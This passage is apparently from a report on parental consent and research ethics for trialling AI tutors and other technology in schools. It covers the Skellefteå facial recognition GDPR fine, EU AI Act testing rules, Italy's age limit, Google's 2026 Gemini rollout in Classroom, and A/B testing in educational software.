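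The parents saw opt-in and opt-out as about equally appropriate for classroom observation and for sessions where pupils help to design something. They preferred opt-in by a small margin for questionnaires and focus groups, and by a larger one for interviews, diaries, clinical studies and "data donation", in which people give researchers their own digital records. Parents of secondary pupils rated opt-out higher on average than parents of primary pupils did (4.34 compared with 3.91).

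None of the videos covered AI tutors or assigning pupils at random. The Medly trials combined ordinary tests, which resemble questionnaires, with records of how much each pupil used the platform, which are closer to data donation. The parents had also joined a paid survey panel and agreed to take part in academic research, so they may be more comfortable with research than most parents.

Van Woudenberg and colleagues suggest that a school's agreement might be enough when a study is part of the curriculum, which supports Harrison and colleagues. But this suggestion is Van Woudenberg and colleagues' own, as the survey did not ask parents to rate a headteacher's consent as a substitute for theirs.

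Parents liked a mixed procedure, rating it 5.45. A parent opts in once, at the start of the school year, to a series of studies on a particular topic, then hears about each study and can opt out of it. This would suit small trials that teachers repeat several times a year, because the school would have to collect consent forms only once.

### What British guidance expects

British guidance does not settle the question, because universities set different defaults. Under St Mary's University's *Ethical guidelines for conducting research with children or young people*, researchers should get opt-in parental consent for anyone under 18. *Ethical Matters*, from the University of York's psychology department, also makes opt-in the default, and the department's ethics committee pays particular attention to requests for opt-out.

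The University of Oxford's *Research on Teachers and Teaching in Educational Settings* (2025) is more permissive. It favours opt-in because opt-out gives children and parents less control, but it allows opt-out for some classroom research if researchers can justify it, for example by needing a representative sample. The procedure covers research on teachers and teaching and excludes studies that focus on individual pupils' learning. The Medly trials tested every pupil, so the procedure probably wouldn't cover them, although it does allow researchers to try out new teaching methods systematically.

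Oxford also explains how to give parents a real chance to refuse:

- The school writes each pupil's name on the letter, and a child whose letter was never sent stays out of the study.
- The school also emails or texts the parents, and may send a reminder before the deadline.
- The information is simple enough for a 12-year-old to read.
- Parents have a reasonable time to reply and can still withdraw their child later.
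- Pupils who do not take part get work of equal educational value.

The two-week deadline that EEF typically sets seems reasonable. Researchers should also compare refusals between schools. *Sources of potential bias when combining routine data linkage* describes a national survey of secondary pupils in which one school accounted for 42.5 per cent of parental refusals in the part of the sample where researchers asked to link pupils' records. Parents there may have been unusually worried, or the school may have been better at telling them they could refuse. A school with no refusals is also worth phoning, in case the letters never went out.

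The University of Oxford has previously accepted that schools constantly try new ways of teaching. Under its 2019 version of the procedure, researchers who had convinced a school that a new method was safe did not have to convince every parent too. But parents still got a letter from the school and the researchers, with an opt-out form.

BERA comes closest to supporting Harrison and colleagues, since it recognises that school leaders may agree on behalf of pupils in large studies across many settings. But it still expects researchers to offer information so that participants can opt out, and to tell potential participants who commissioned the study. A family would probably want to know that Medly was paying for a trial of its own product.

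### Whether silence counts as consent

The obvious objection to opt-out is that a parent's silence doesn't show consent, because they may have meant to refuse and forgotten to reply. A parent who signs a form has at least made a decision.

Defenders of opt-out can reply that silence is not refusal either. In a 1989 study cited by van Woudenberg and colleagues, Ellickson and Hawes found that parents who had not returned an opt-in form were about ten times more likely to be willing than unwilling. If that ratio held for the 60 missing forms in the invented algebra trial, opt-in would wrongly leave out about 55 children whose parents were content for them to take part, and opt-out would wrongly include about 5 whose parents were not.

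Opt-out is more accurately called notice with a right of veto than consent. Whether that is enough depends on what happens to the five children. Half an hour a week of science revision would do them little harm, and their parents could stop it with a short message. A camera in a preschool or a chatbot that discusses pupils' feelings would be different, because the parents might not be able to put things right afterwards.

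The evidence on bias therefore supports opt-out consent for a trial like Medly's, but not leaving parents out altogether. Koning and van der Rijst estimate that about 5 per cent of parents really do not want their child in a given study. In the Medly trials that would have been about 46 pupils, far fewer than the 285 who missed the second test.

Schools can also require an answer so that they don't have to interpret silence. Koning and van der Rijst mention a procedure that required parents to respond either way and produced a response rate of 85 per cent. A school that already collects permissions online could add one question about the trial, with "yes" and "no" equally easy to click, and phone the families who have not answered. Ruiz-Canela and colleagues say that the effort to get forms back should be proportionate to the risks and benefits of the research. For four weeks of revision,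 one online question and a reminder would be proportionate.

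## The Swedish facial recognition trial and European law on consent

An upper secondary school in Skellefteå, in northern Sweden, tried out facial recognition on pupils with their guardians' explicit consent. The Swedish data protection authority, Datainspektionen, still fined the municipality because it did not believe that consent could be freely given in this situation. Its decision, *Tillsyn enligt EU:s dataskyddsförordning 2016/679* (2019), matters to anyone who tests AI in a European state school.

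### A camera at the classroom door

The three-week pilot involved 22 pupils. A camera filmed them as they walked into a classroom, and software compared the images with photographs the school had registered beforehand. The school kept the face data and names on an offline computer in a locked cupboard. Teachers could still take attendance the old way for pupils who declined, and those who had agreed could withdraw at any time.

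The municipality wanted to save time. It estimated that taking attendance took ten minutes of each lesson and that the cameras would save the school 17,280 hours a year. Ten minutes for 22 pupils is about 27 seconds per pupil, which seems slow. The municipality also said that the manual register contained mistakes and that facial recognition was the best of the methods it had tested. It noted in one of its documents that the software needed many pictures of each pupil and might not recognise someone in a headscarf.

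The authority found out about the pilot from the media. In August 2019 it fined the municipality 200,000 kronor, about 20,000 euros, and warned it not to use the system again. The maximum fine for a Swedish public authority is 10 million kronor, according to IMY's *Facial recognition in school renders Sweden's first GDPR fine* (2019). The authority reduced the fine because the class was small and the trial short, but increased it because the data was sensitive and the pupils depended on the school. Tommy Lindmark, the municipality's IT strategist, was surprised. He told Infosecurity Magazine (*Facial Recognition Technology Creates a Fine Mess in Sweden*) that the work had been done very well and that the law was not keeping pace with technology.

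The municipality appealed, but the Administrative Court of Appeal in Stockholm upheld the fine and agreed that the consent was not voluntary, according to MLex's *Facial recognition usage by Swedish school* (2021). The municipality could still appeal to the Supreme Administrative Court. A court in Marseille had reached a similar conclusion in February 2020 about facial recognition gates at French high schools. Biometric Update covered that case in *French high court rules against biometric facial recognition use in high schools*.

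### Why the families' consent did not count

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation needs a legal basis to process personal data. Consent is one such basis, but it must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. According to the regulation's preamble, consent is unlikely to be free when one side has much more power, particularly if that side is a public authority.

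Datainspektionen found such an imbalance between the school and its pupils in Skellefteå. Pupils depend on their school for grades, student finance and their chances of further study or work. Swedish schools also have a legal duty to deal with absence, and attendance records have consequences for pupils.

The authority did not rule out consent in schools altogether. It cited a government inquiry that thought consent could be appropriate for school photographs, for example, because a pupil who stays out of the school directory loses very little.

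Pupils did not have to use the camera, and those who refused were still marked present and faced no obvious penalty. The municipality could reasonably have cited this in its defence, but the authority held that having a choice is not enough for valid consent and that the relationship between the municipality and the pupils also matters.

The decision concerns consent as a legal basis for processing data, not consent to take part in research. A study may need families' consent to take part even when consent could not make the data processing lawful.

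Suppose the algebra tutor trial took place in a Swedish municipal school. The team would still ask the guardians to agree, and both might have to sign if they share custody. But the school's legal basis for processing the data would probably be its public task of teaching, so the letter home should not say that the school may use a child's data because the guardians consented. If it did, and the authority later found the consent invalid, the team might have no lawful basis for the data it had already collected.

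The effect of withdrawal also depends on the legal basis. If the basis is consent, the organisation must stop relying on it once the family withdraws. If the basis is a public task, the family can object to the processing, but the organisation can sometimes refuse. Researchers who want withdrawal to cover data should promise this in the letter, because the law may not require them to delete anything.

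If pupils depend on the school too much to consent freely to data processing, the same pressure must affect their consent to the study, which is a problem for ethics boards. The pressure is mostly to agree, so a pupil who refuses almost certainly means it, while one who agrees may just be going along with the school. Researchers therefore have good reason to ask pupils for consent and to respect every refusal, but signed forms are weak evidence that a trial is acceptable.

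### Public tasks and sensitive data

A public body can process data without consent when this is necessary for a task that the law gives it. The Swedish education act requires upper secondary pupils to attend lessons, and headteachers must normally tell guardians about unexplained absence the same day. A school can therefore lawfully keep an ordinary attendance register without families' consent.

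The more a method intrudes on people's privacy, the more precise the law authorizing it must be. Datainspektionen found a legal basis for recording attendance but no law that expressly allowed schools to do it with sensitive data. For the algebra tutor, a record of which exercises each pupil has finished would be easy to justify as part of teaching, but a recording of every pupil's voice would be much harder to justify. The company would need a separate legal basis to train its own model on the logs, because it could not rely on the school's teaching task.

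The GDPR has extra rules for sensitive data, which includes data about health, religion and ethnicity, and biometric data used to identify someone. Organisations may process such data only if they have a legal basis and also qualify for a specific exception. Explicit consent is one exception, but it did not apply in Skellefteå, for the same reason that consent failed as a legal basis.

The municipality also relied on laws about efficient administration and school absence. Swedish law has an exception for handling official cases, but the authority decided that taking attendance does not count as one because it does not end in a formal decision. Another exception covers processing that is necessary for an important public interest and does not intrude unduly on privacy. The authority ruled that this exception was not meant for routine work such as attendance, and that filming dependent children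 in their everyday surroundings was an undue intrusion anyway.

The GDPR has a separate exception for scientific research, which requires a basis in law and safeguards for the people studied. The exception played no part in the decision because the municipality was running a pilot to improve its administration, and Datainspektionen pointed out that the GDPR has no exemption for pilots. A university with ethics approval might have had a better legal claim, but it would still have needed to show that the data was necessary. Datainspektionen found that the school could take attendance in less intrusive ways, so the processing was disproportionate even though it covered only 22 pupils and the data was kept in a locked cupboard.

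The authority did not discuss what the camera did with the faces of pupils who had declined. Facial recognition software has to analyse a face to determine whether it is on its list. If those pupils used the same door, the system probably processed their faces too, unless someone switched it off.

An algebra tutor doesn't need facial data, but its logs will contain sensitive data if a pupil mentions an illness. The team could reduce this problem by telling pupils what not to type and, after a safety check, deleting any sensitive passages before anyone analyses the logs.

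### Impact assessments

The GDPR requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it processes data in a way that is likely to pose a high risk to people. The organisation must describe the processing and its purpose, judge whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to people's rights, and explain how it will reduce them. If the risk would remain high, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before starting.

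The municipality had written a risk assessment but concluded that no special assessment was needed. Its reasons included the guardians' consent, the offline computer and the plan to delete the data after the trial. These are mostly security measures, and they do not explain why the school needed to recognise faces. Datainspektionen found that the municipality should have carried out a proper assessment and consulted the regulator beforehand.

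An AI tutor trial would probably need an impact assessment too, because it uses new technology to collect detailed records about children. The assessment would overlap with ethics review but serve a different purpose. An ethics board might approve a tutor because it is unlikely to harm pupils' learning, without asking whether the company needs their full names. The people doing the impact assessment should ask about the names, but they might not notice if the tutor teaches badly. The team could save work by giving each group the other's documents.

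### Which school AI the EU AI Act covers

The GDPR applies to personal data whether or not an organisation uses AI. The EU AI Act, a 2024 law, adds rules for AI systems according to their risk. Its Annex III lists four educational uses as high-risk:

- deciding who gets into a school or course, or assigning people to one;
- evaluating what pupils have learned, including when the result steers their further learning;
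- assessing what level of education someone should receive;
- detecting cheating and other prohibited behaviour in tests.

An algebra tutor that chooses each pupil's next exercise from their earlier answers probably falls under the second use. A chatbot that only gives hints when a pupil asks may not be high-risk. Companies can also argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow preparatory task, but they can't if the system profiles individuals. The Skellefteå camera would probably be high-risk because Annex III also lists systems that identify people remotely by their biometric data.

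The EU AI Act bans AI that infers people's emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. A company therefore cannot sell schools a camera that rates how bored each pupil looks, even if every parent consents. The ban protects teachers as well. The Act defines emotion recognition as relying on biometric data, such as faces and voices, so an AI tutor that guesses from typed messages that a pupil is frustrated is probably allowed.

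The Act does not apply to AI systems developed and put into use solely for scientific research, so a university that builds an AI tutor only for an experiment may be exempt. On a strict reading, even an emotion detector used only for research would fall outside the ban, although the GDPR and ethics review would still apply. The Act also excludes research and testing before a product is released, but not tests in real-world conditions. A company that tries out an unfinished tutor in a classroom therefore cannot avoid the Act by describing the trial as research.

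### Testing unreleased systems in classrooms

Under *Article 60* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a company can test a high-risk system in real-world conditions before releasing it. The company must first get a testing plan approved by the national market surveillance authority, which checks that products follow the rules. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules this out. A parent's silence, however, does not count as consent under the Act.

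The company must also register the test. By default, only the authorities can see the entry, so parents may receive a registration number that they cannot look up. The test may last only as long as necessary, up to six months, but the company can extend it by another six months if it notifies the authority. These limits would allow a ten-week algebra test but not the two-year Tennessee trial.

Article 60 requires the company to "appropriately" protect subjects who are vulnerable because of their age or disability, which leaves a lot of room for interpretation. If a school takes part, the company must tell it everything relevant to its decision and sign an agreement that divides up their responsibilities. The company must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, such as an unfair mark, although this does not make up for what pupils failed to learn during the term.

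Article 61 contains the separate rules on consent. According to Springlex's *Article 61 Informed consent to participate in testing in real world conditions*, the company must explain the test's purpose, conditions, likely duration and possible inconvenience, and obtain informed consent before anyone takes part. It must also explain how to refuse, withdraw or ask for a decision to be reversed. Participants or their legal representatives receive a dated copy of the consent. DATUREX's *Art. 61 AI Act* notes that participants can withdraw at any time without being disadvantaged. They can also ask the company to delete their personal data, but withdrawal does not affect what the company has already done.

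Article 61 is stricter than the American rules. It has no exemption for normal educational practices, and ethics boards cannot waive its requirements just because forms are hard to collect. Opt-out consent would not be enough, since the Act defines informed consent, according to Springlex, as a "specific, unambiguous and voluntary expression" of willingness to take part in a particular test.

That definition concerns taking part in a test, whereas the GDPR's concerns the processing of data. People easily confuse the two. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 61* even attaches the GDPR's definition to the word "consent" in its copy of the law. A company that follows Article 61 still needs a legal basis for processing the data.

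Article 61 also requires consent to be freely given, which raises the same problem as the Skellefteå trial. The Act does not explain how a pupil can consent freely in a compulsory lesson. The best answer is probably to make the test optional, like a school photograph and unlike the attendance register, with the usual safeguards for pupils who refuse.

The Act leaves it to national law to set the age at which children can consent for themselves and whether one parent's consent is enough. It does not require an ethics board, but it keeps in place any ethical review required by EU or national law.

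Articles 60 and 61 cover only high-risk systems that are not yet on the market. Medly and Khanmigo are already released, so a European trial of a tutor like either of them would not need Article 61 consent. Families could therefore have a stronger legal right to refuse an unreleased tutor than a released one that nobody has tested properly.

### What already applies

The EU changed the timetable in July 2026 with the Digital Omnibus on AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) explains that the technical standards companies need and the national supervision arrangements were both late. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025, last updated October 2026) adds that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and that only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared.

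National Law Review includes education among the areas with a later deadline. The delay does not affect the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, as the law firm COBALT points out in COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The dates in the amended *Article 113* give the following position for schools:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions in schools | 2 February 2025 |
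| Telling people that they are interacting with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Testing in real-world conditions (Articles 60 and 61) | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk educational AI | 2 December 2027, previously 2 August 2026 |

The testing rules therefore apply now, but their effect is less clear. They only cover high-risk systems, and the article that classifies educational AI as high-risk has been delayed until December 2027. Until then, a company can release such a system without meeting the high-risk duties. It may find it easier to launch an AI grading tool than to test it under Article 60, which requires an approved plan and every pupil's consent. A careful company would follow the testing rules anyway, and a school could make this a condition of taking part.

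The transparency duty could affect trials like Eedi's, in which pupils did not know which messages an AI had drafted. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a reprint of the Act with a commentary, gives chatbots as an example of systems that could deceive people about who they are talking to. The British trials are outside EU law, but in an EU country, a company running a similar trial might argue that pupils were really dealing with the tutor who approved each message.

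### Italy's age limit

Italy goes further than the EU by making parental consent a condition of children's access to AI. Law 132 of September 2025 requires consent from whoever holds parental responsibility before a child under 14 can access AI technologies and before anyone processes the resulting data (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025). Pupils aged 14 to 17 can consent to the data processing themselves if the information about it is easy to find and understand.

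The law applies equally to research and ordinary lessons. All the pupils in the algebra trial are 12 or 13, so on a plain reading each would need a parent's consent to use the tutor, even if the researchers collected no data about them. Under the American rules, by contrast, a child who uses a tutor may not count as a research subject if nobody studies the child's data. A pupil who turned 14 during the trial could decide about the data without a parent, so the team would need to ask that pupil directly.

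The Italian rule on access does not specify whether one parent's consent is enough, or what a school should do if one family refuses a tutor that the whole class uses. It also requires compliance with the GDPR, so the reasoning in the Skellefteå case could still apply. A parent's signature might satisfy the Italian rule without giving a state school a valid legal basis for processing the data.

The Italian rule lets parents veto the tutor but does not improve it. Parents can refuse a bad product only if someone explains what is wrong with it, and a school that wants to use the product may not be the best one to explain this.

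### Privacy International's case against relying on consent

The campaign group Privacy International doubts that consent can protect pupils from intrusive technology. Its *Consent in Schools*, published on 2 December 2026, argues that the conditions for meaningful consent are much harder to meet in a school than elsewhere.

Its main argument is that families cannot easily leave a school. Education is a human right and some schooling is compulsory in most countries, so parents who keep a child at home may face prosecution. Other local schools may use the same technology, charge fees or be religious. Home schooling takes time, money and skill, and a child with a disability may depend on the support at a particular school.

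This argument is convincing when a school adopts a system for everyone and refusing it means leaving, but less so for a trial in which a pupil can refuse the AI tutor and do a worksheet in the same classroom. Datainspektionen went further than the argument requires by rejecting consent in Skellefteå even though pupils could refuse the camera and stay in the class.

Treating consent as too weak a legal basis could also deprive parents of the chance to refuse. A school that cannot rely on consent to use data may rely on its public task instead, and then it has no legal need to ask parents, though it must still inform them. Privacy International stresses that the GDPR's other principles apply whatever families have agreed to. Organisations may collect only the data they need, and they must assess beforehand whether high-risk processing is necessary and proportionate.

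Families are poorly placed to make that assessment because they rarely know what other methods a school considered or how well those worked. An ethics board or data protection officer can ask for this information before anyone writes to parents. In Skellefteå, either could have asked whether teachers might save most of the ten minutes by ticking names on a tablet. If they could, the school would have had no reason to ask families about facial recognition.

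## Google's 2026 Gemini rollout: AI in classrooms without a study

In August 2026 Google made its Gemini chatbot available to pupils of all ages in Google Classroom, which schools use to organise assignments and class materials. More than 150 million students and teachers worldwide use Classroom. Google announced the change on its blog and left it to school administrators to object. By contrast, the school in Skellefteå asked the guardians of 22 pupils for permission before it turned on a camera.

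### On by default in August

Many schools already had Gemini. Google says it opened the separate Gemini app to users of all ages in 2025, but students had to be at least 18 to use Gemini in Google Classroom. On 4 August, Google (2026) told administrators that it would remove this age limit, starting on 10 August on the web and 17 August on mobile devices. Students could then choose an assignment and have Gemini use the teacher's instructions and materials to make flashcards, quizzes or study guides.

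Google described access as "On by default for teachers and students of all ages", but pupils got the new feature only if their administrators had already given them Gemini or Gemini Notebook, a related study tool. If a district had turned Gemini in Classroom off for students, it stayed off. Administrators who wanted it only for older students had to put the under-18s in a separate group and switch it off for them.

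Google therefore relied on permission that administrators had given before the change. *Google Gemini in Classrooms* (SmarterArticles, 2026) argues that districts had agreed to a tool for 18-year-olds and then found that their agreement covered 11-year-olds. The criticism is fair for the Classroom feature but less so for the chatbot, which administrators could already have opened to younger pupils. Still, a district that had allowed the separate app might not have wanted a chatbot next to every assignment.

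*Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Google defended the rollout by saying it had announced the plan in June and that administrators could turn Gemini off at any time. But a high school principal in Ohio learned about the plan from a news story. Justin Reich, who studies education technology at MIT, said that schools normally set aside time to evaluate a new feature before adopting it. Google's competitors were more cautious. Microsoft keeps Copilot off by default for school pupils and excludes those under 13, and Anthropic limits its classroom product to teachers.

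### Restrictions in September and a reversal in November

The two largest American school districts responded in September. New York City announced a one-year pause on generative AI for pupils up to eighth grade (about age 14) and banned companion chatbots in every grade. Los Angeles blocked generative AI tools on student devices in all grades while it wrote a policy.

On 3 November, Phillips (2026), who runs Google's education business, announced new school controls in *Designing responsible AI for learning*. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools* that pupils' school accounts would have Google Search and all three Gemini tools (the app, Notebook and the Classroom feature) "entirely off" until administrators turned them on. Google told the news agency AFP that it had not set a date for the change, according to Kitson (2026) in *Google turns off AI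 for schoolchildren by default*, but McNeal (2026), in *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI*, expected it in 2027.

Search was on the list because Google has built AI into it, so schools that wanted no AI at all would have to give up Search. Later that day Google explained that schools could enable Search without Gemini, but Search would still include AI-generated answers (*Google clarifies school AI policy, but dispute over student searches remains*, 2026). Kelly Gonez, a Los Angeles school board member, called the announcement a "very cynical effort" to hold districts hostage. Her district has reportedly used another company's app to block the AI summaries in Search since September (Merod, 2026, *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?*).

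| Step | Who had a say |
|---|---|
| Utah makes Gemini available to all its schools from autumn 2026 | The state board of education, in a partnership with Google |
| Google turns on Gemini in Classroom for all ages, August | Administrators, through settings they had already chosen and could change |
| New York and Los Angeles restrict AI, September | The districts |
| Google announces that its AI will be off by default, November | Administrators and teachers, whom Google says it surveyed; administrators then decide for each school or district |

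CBS News' *Google to end search access for schools that block its AI tools* is the source for the survey. Individual parents and pupils did not get to decide at any step. The Utah agreement covers every school in a state with roughly 680,000 pupils, according to Google's *Utah State brings Gemini for Education to all K-12 schools*. In research terms, it resembles a gatekeeper agreement that is not followed by parental consent. The bans also made the decision for everyone, including parents who might have wanted their child to have an AI tutor.

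### Why no ethics board reviewed the rollout

American research rules cover projects designed to produce generalisable knowledge. Google was launching a product, and the schools that left Gemini on were choosing a teaching tool. Neither therefore needed approval from an ethics board, regardless of the number of children involved or the risk to them.

If a district turns on Gemini in all 40 of its schools, it is making an ordinary decision about software. If it instead randomly chooses 20 schools, compares their test scores with those of the other 20 and publishes the result for other districts, it is doing research. An ethics board may then have to review the plan, even though half as many pupils get the chatbot. The board might find the study exempt as a comparison of normal teaching methods, but somebody would at least have to describe the chatbot and ask how it could affect pupils' learning.

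Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that reviews children's technology, tested the school version of Gemini on 13 mental health topics and found that it missed signs of psychosis, mania and ADHD. Administrators who turn Gemini on cannot prevent pupils from discussing mental health with it. Meltzer (2026) reports in *Google promises to stop doing students' homework for them* that reviewers also found pupils could easily get Gemini to complete assignments. The Turkish trial had already linked lower exam scores to a chatbot that gave answers.

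Kevin McKee of Google DeepMind, who co-led the Eedi trial, told Meltzer that AI models are trained to do the user's work, whereas pupils need to do the work themselves to learn. Google plans to address this with Guided Learning, a mode that takes pupils through questions and examples. But in the version that Common Sense Media assessed in January 2026, pupils could easily leave Guided Learning and get a full essay, according to SmarterArticles. Good results from a guided tutor, such as those from Sierra Leone, are therefore weak evidence about a chatbot whose guidance pupils can switch off.

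### COPPA and schools that consent for parents

Privacy law does apply to product launches. The main federal law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), generally requires a company to get a parent's verifiable consent before it collects personal information online from a child under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the law, which covers services aimed at children and other services whose operators know a user is under 13. It does not require a service to teach well, and it gives no rights to pupils aged 13 or over.

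In schools, parents often never see a consent request. Under long-standing FTC guidance, a school can consent on parents' behalf if the company uses the data only for the school's educational purposes and not for other commercial ones. This saves teachers from collecting thirty signatures for every app. Critics object that a school may know little about what the company does with the data, and that parents lose a decision Congress gave them.

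In 2023 the FTC took action against Edmodo, a classroom platform that had used children's data for advertising. The FTC also accused Edmodo of leaving schools to obtain parents' consent without giving the schools the information they needed to do it properly. When a school consents without understanding the data collection, the child is no better protected than when a parent signs a form without reading it.

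The FTC had proposed adding school consent to its COPPA rule, with conditions, but left it out of the amendments it published in April 2025. It wanted to avoid conflicting with the Department of Education's planned changes to FERPA, the student-records law. School consent therefore still rests on guidance.

Companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the new requirements in the 2025 amendments, so these were in force before Google's August rollout. Companies may not keep children's data indefinitely, and they need separate parental consent to disclose it to third parties unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC said that disclosure for training AI is not integral. The algebra team would include a similar separate question about training on its consent form. But the consent requirement covers disclosure to others, so it does not settle how a company may use the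 data internally.

According to Neowin's *Google brings Gemini to all Workspace for Education subscribers*, Google's education terms cover pupils' use of Gemini and promise "enterprise-grade data protections". FERPA lets schools share records with a contractor without parental consent if the contractor does work for the school under its direct control. Some states add their own rules. Jiang reports that Ohio has required every district to have an AI policy since summer 2026. None of these rules requires evidence that a chatbot helps pupils learn.

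### A/B tests inside school software

A company can also run experiments inside a product that schools already use. In an A/B test, the software randomly shows some users version A and others version B, and the company compares what they do. The versions might differ in the colour of a button or in whether a tutor gives a hint before the answer. Pupils usually can't tell that a test is running, because each sees only one version.

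In a well-known example, the publisher Pearson used its college software to show encouraging messages after wrong quiz answers to students at randomly selected colleges, and later published the results. *Is It Ethical to Run Learning Experiments On Students Without Their Knowledge?* (Tamez-Robledo, 2021) describes the argument that followed among education researchers. Jenessa Peterson of the Learning Agency asked why it should be wrong to compare two versions in secret if it would be acceptable to give either one to everyone.

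Collin Lynch, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, replied that nobody knows a version is harmless until someone has tested it. If it turns out to be worse, some pupils and their teacher bear the consequences. He would prefer pupils to try both versions in turn. He also thought education differs from Facebook because people can choose not to use Facebook.

David Porcaro, who had worked on the Pearson study, said the company had concluded that telling students about the study would affect the results. He found the public's reaction "upside down" because people fear a structured experiment that leads to improvements but may welcome an untested new feature that does harm. Steven Ritter of Carnegie Learning, which makes maths software, said his company constantly changes its product and is obliged to find out, as far as it can, whether the changes help.

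Ritter's point is a persuasive case for testing, but not for secrecy. A school could tell families each September that its software compares different versions of hints and exercises, and at the end of the year publish what the company learned. Pupils would not know which version they had, so the notice should have little effect on most tests' results. A company should ask before it runs tests on graded material, which Porcaro said users are less comfortable with. A test that lets some pupils see full answers also needs more than a line in an annual notice, because the company can't call it harmless given the Turkish results.

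A test can involve far fewer pupils than a rollout. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a loss of a fifth of a standard deviation, like the one in Turkey, a company comparing two versions needs about 780 pupils in total if it randomises them individually. If it assigns whole classes of 25 to the same version, and a fifth of the variation in scores lies between classes, it needs about 4,500. If everyone gets the feature in the same week, there is no comparison group, and a loss of that size could easily go unnoticed among millions of pupils.

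### Why people object to the comparison

Peterson had in mind research on how people judge experiments. In 2019 Michelle Meyer, Patrick Heck and colleagues reported 16 studies with 5,873 participants in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. Some participants read that the director had the checklist printed on every doctor's badge, and others read that the director put it on posters. A third group read that the director randomly assigned patients to one of the two approaches to see which worked better. Participants rated how appropriate the director's decision was.

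Meyer and colleagues found that people often rated an experiment comparing two policies as less appropriate than either policy on its own, though both were harmless and nobody knew which was better. The pattern appeared across nine domains, including health care, self-driving cars and poverty reduction, and was as strong among people with more education and scientific knowledge. Some participants seemed to think that a policy for half the population needs consent but a policy for everyone does not. Others seemed to assume that experts already know what works. No single explanation accounted for the whole effect.

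Later studies disagree about how general the effect is. In 2020 Heck and colleagues had the same people judge both policies and the experiment, and many rated the experiment below even the policy they liked less. Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn found that people dislike a company's experiment no more than the worst condition it tests. In a 2023 replication using other scenarios, Nina Mazar and colleagues concluded that the aversion does not appear to generalise. It would therefore be rash to assume that most parents would object to a fair test of two harmless hints.

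### Two opposite lessons

One lesson is to relax the consent rules for research. If a school may give every pupil a new tool without asking, it seems perverse to require consent forms when it gives the tool to half of them and checks the results. The algebra team has to chase 60 missing forms for a ten-week trial, while a district can turn on Gemini for every pupil by changing a setting.

The other lesson is to hold rollouts to a higher standard. James O'Hagan, who oversees digital services for a Wisconsin school district, argued in August that the default should be "requiring permission, not automatic adoption". Meyer and colleagues' findings can also support this view. If people accept a universal policy because they assume experts have checked it, they are mistaken whenever nobody has. The survey results show that people judge experiments and rollouts inconsistently, but not which judgement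 they should change.

The case for relaxing consent also depends on both options being acceptable on their own. This was plausible for Pearson's encouraging messages but not true of Gemini in August 2026, since the two largest districts restricted such tools within weeks. A general notice seems enough for small changes to software that pupils already use. The case for raising the standard of the rollout is stronger than the case for relaxing consent when a chatbot is new to them.

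Parents need not sign a form for every new feature, which would give them too many requests to handle. Google could have opened Gemini in Classroom to a few willing districts first, used a lottery to decide which schools started early, and published the results before expanding. Instead, it planned for the feature to appear everywhere within one to three days. A district can still insist on a staged start because it controls the setting that turns the feature on, but research rules may then require it to do more paperwork than a district that turns everything on at once.

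The Trump administration is considering making school internet subsidies conditional on limiting technology use or letting parents opt out, according to Meltzer. An opt-out would give families roughly the choice that many school trials already offer. It would work only if teachers had another way to teach the lesson. A pupil whose parents opted out of Gemini at school might also still have it on a phone.

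## The Dutch procedures for ethics boards that review AI in education

No ethics board reviewed Google's Gemini rollout. When a board does review a study of AI in schools, it asks the researchers what could go wrong, how likely that is and what they will do about it. Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions*, object that these questions assume somebody can predict the harm, which is often impossible with a new technology. A board can ask only about effects that people have already thought of, such as a tutor helping pupils procrastinate, or work alone on a screen leaving them less time with classmates.

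The four researchers, from universities in Amsterdam, Rotterdam and Delft, therefore propose procedures that rely less on forecasts. Research teams would start small, look for harm and stop if they found it.

### Sixteen conditions for an experimental technology

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology and one of the four, had developed the underlying argument a decade earlier. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) defines a technology as experimental if people have little experience of using it. Society then faces a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change it but don't know its effects. By the time they know the effects, they may depend on it too much to change it. For example, a school might not discover that pupils rely on an AI tutor until it has thrown out its textbooks and rewritten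 the homework.

Van de Poel prefers to introduce a technology gradually, watch what happens and adjust. To work out when this is acceptable, he sorted the rules in the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the US Common Rule under four principles of medical ethics. He then adapted them into sixteen conditions for technology:

- Seven concern avoiding harm. Experimenters should first use other reasonable ways to learn about the risks. They should monitor the experiment while respecting privacy, be willing to change or stop it, contain the risks and scale up deliberately. They should also avoid locking people in to the technology or weakening their ability to cope with surprises.
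- Two concern doing good. It must be reasonable to expect some benefit to society, and everyone must know who is responsible for running, monitoring and stopping the experiment.
- Four concern autonomy. Participants must receive information, have some influence over the experiment and be able to withdraw, and a democratically legitimate body must approve it.
- Three concern justice. Vulnerable people must stay out of the experiment, get extra protection or stand to gain particularly from it. Risks and benefits must fall fairly, and experimenters must be able to reverse any harm or, failing that, compensate for it.

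The conditions do not require the benefits to outweigh the risks, because nobody can compare them without knowing both. They also do not require each person's consent. Van de Poel gives three reasons: it may be impossible to find everyone a technology affects, one person could veto something that benefits many, and the information people need to decide sensibly may not exist yet. He recognises that a majority could sacrifice a few individuals for the common good, and relies on the conditions about influence, withdrawal and justice to prevent this.

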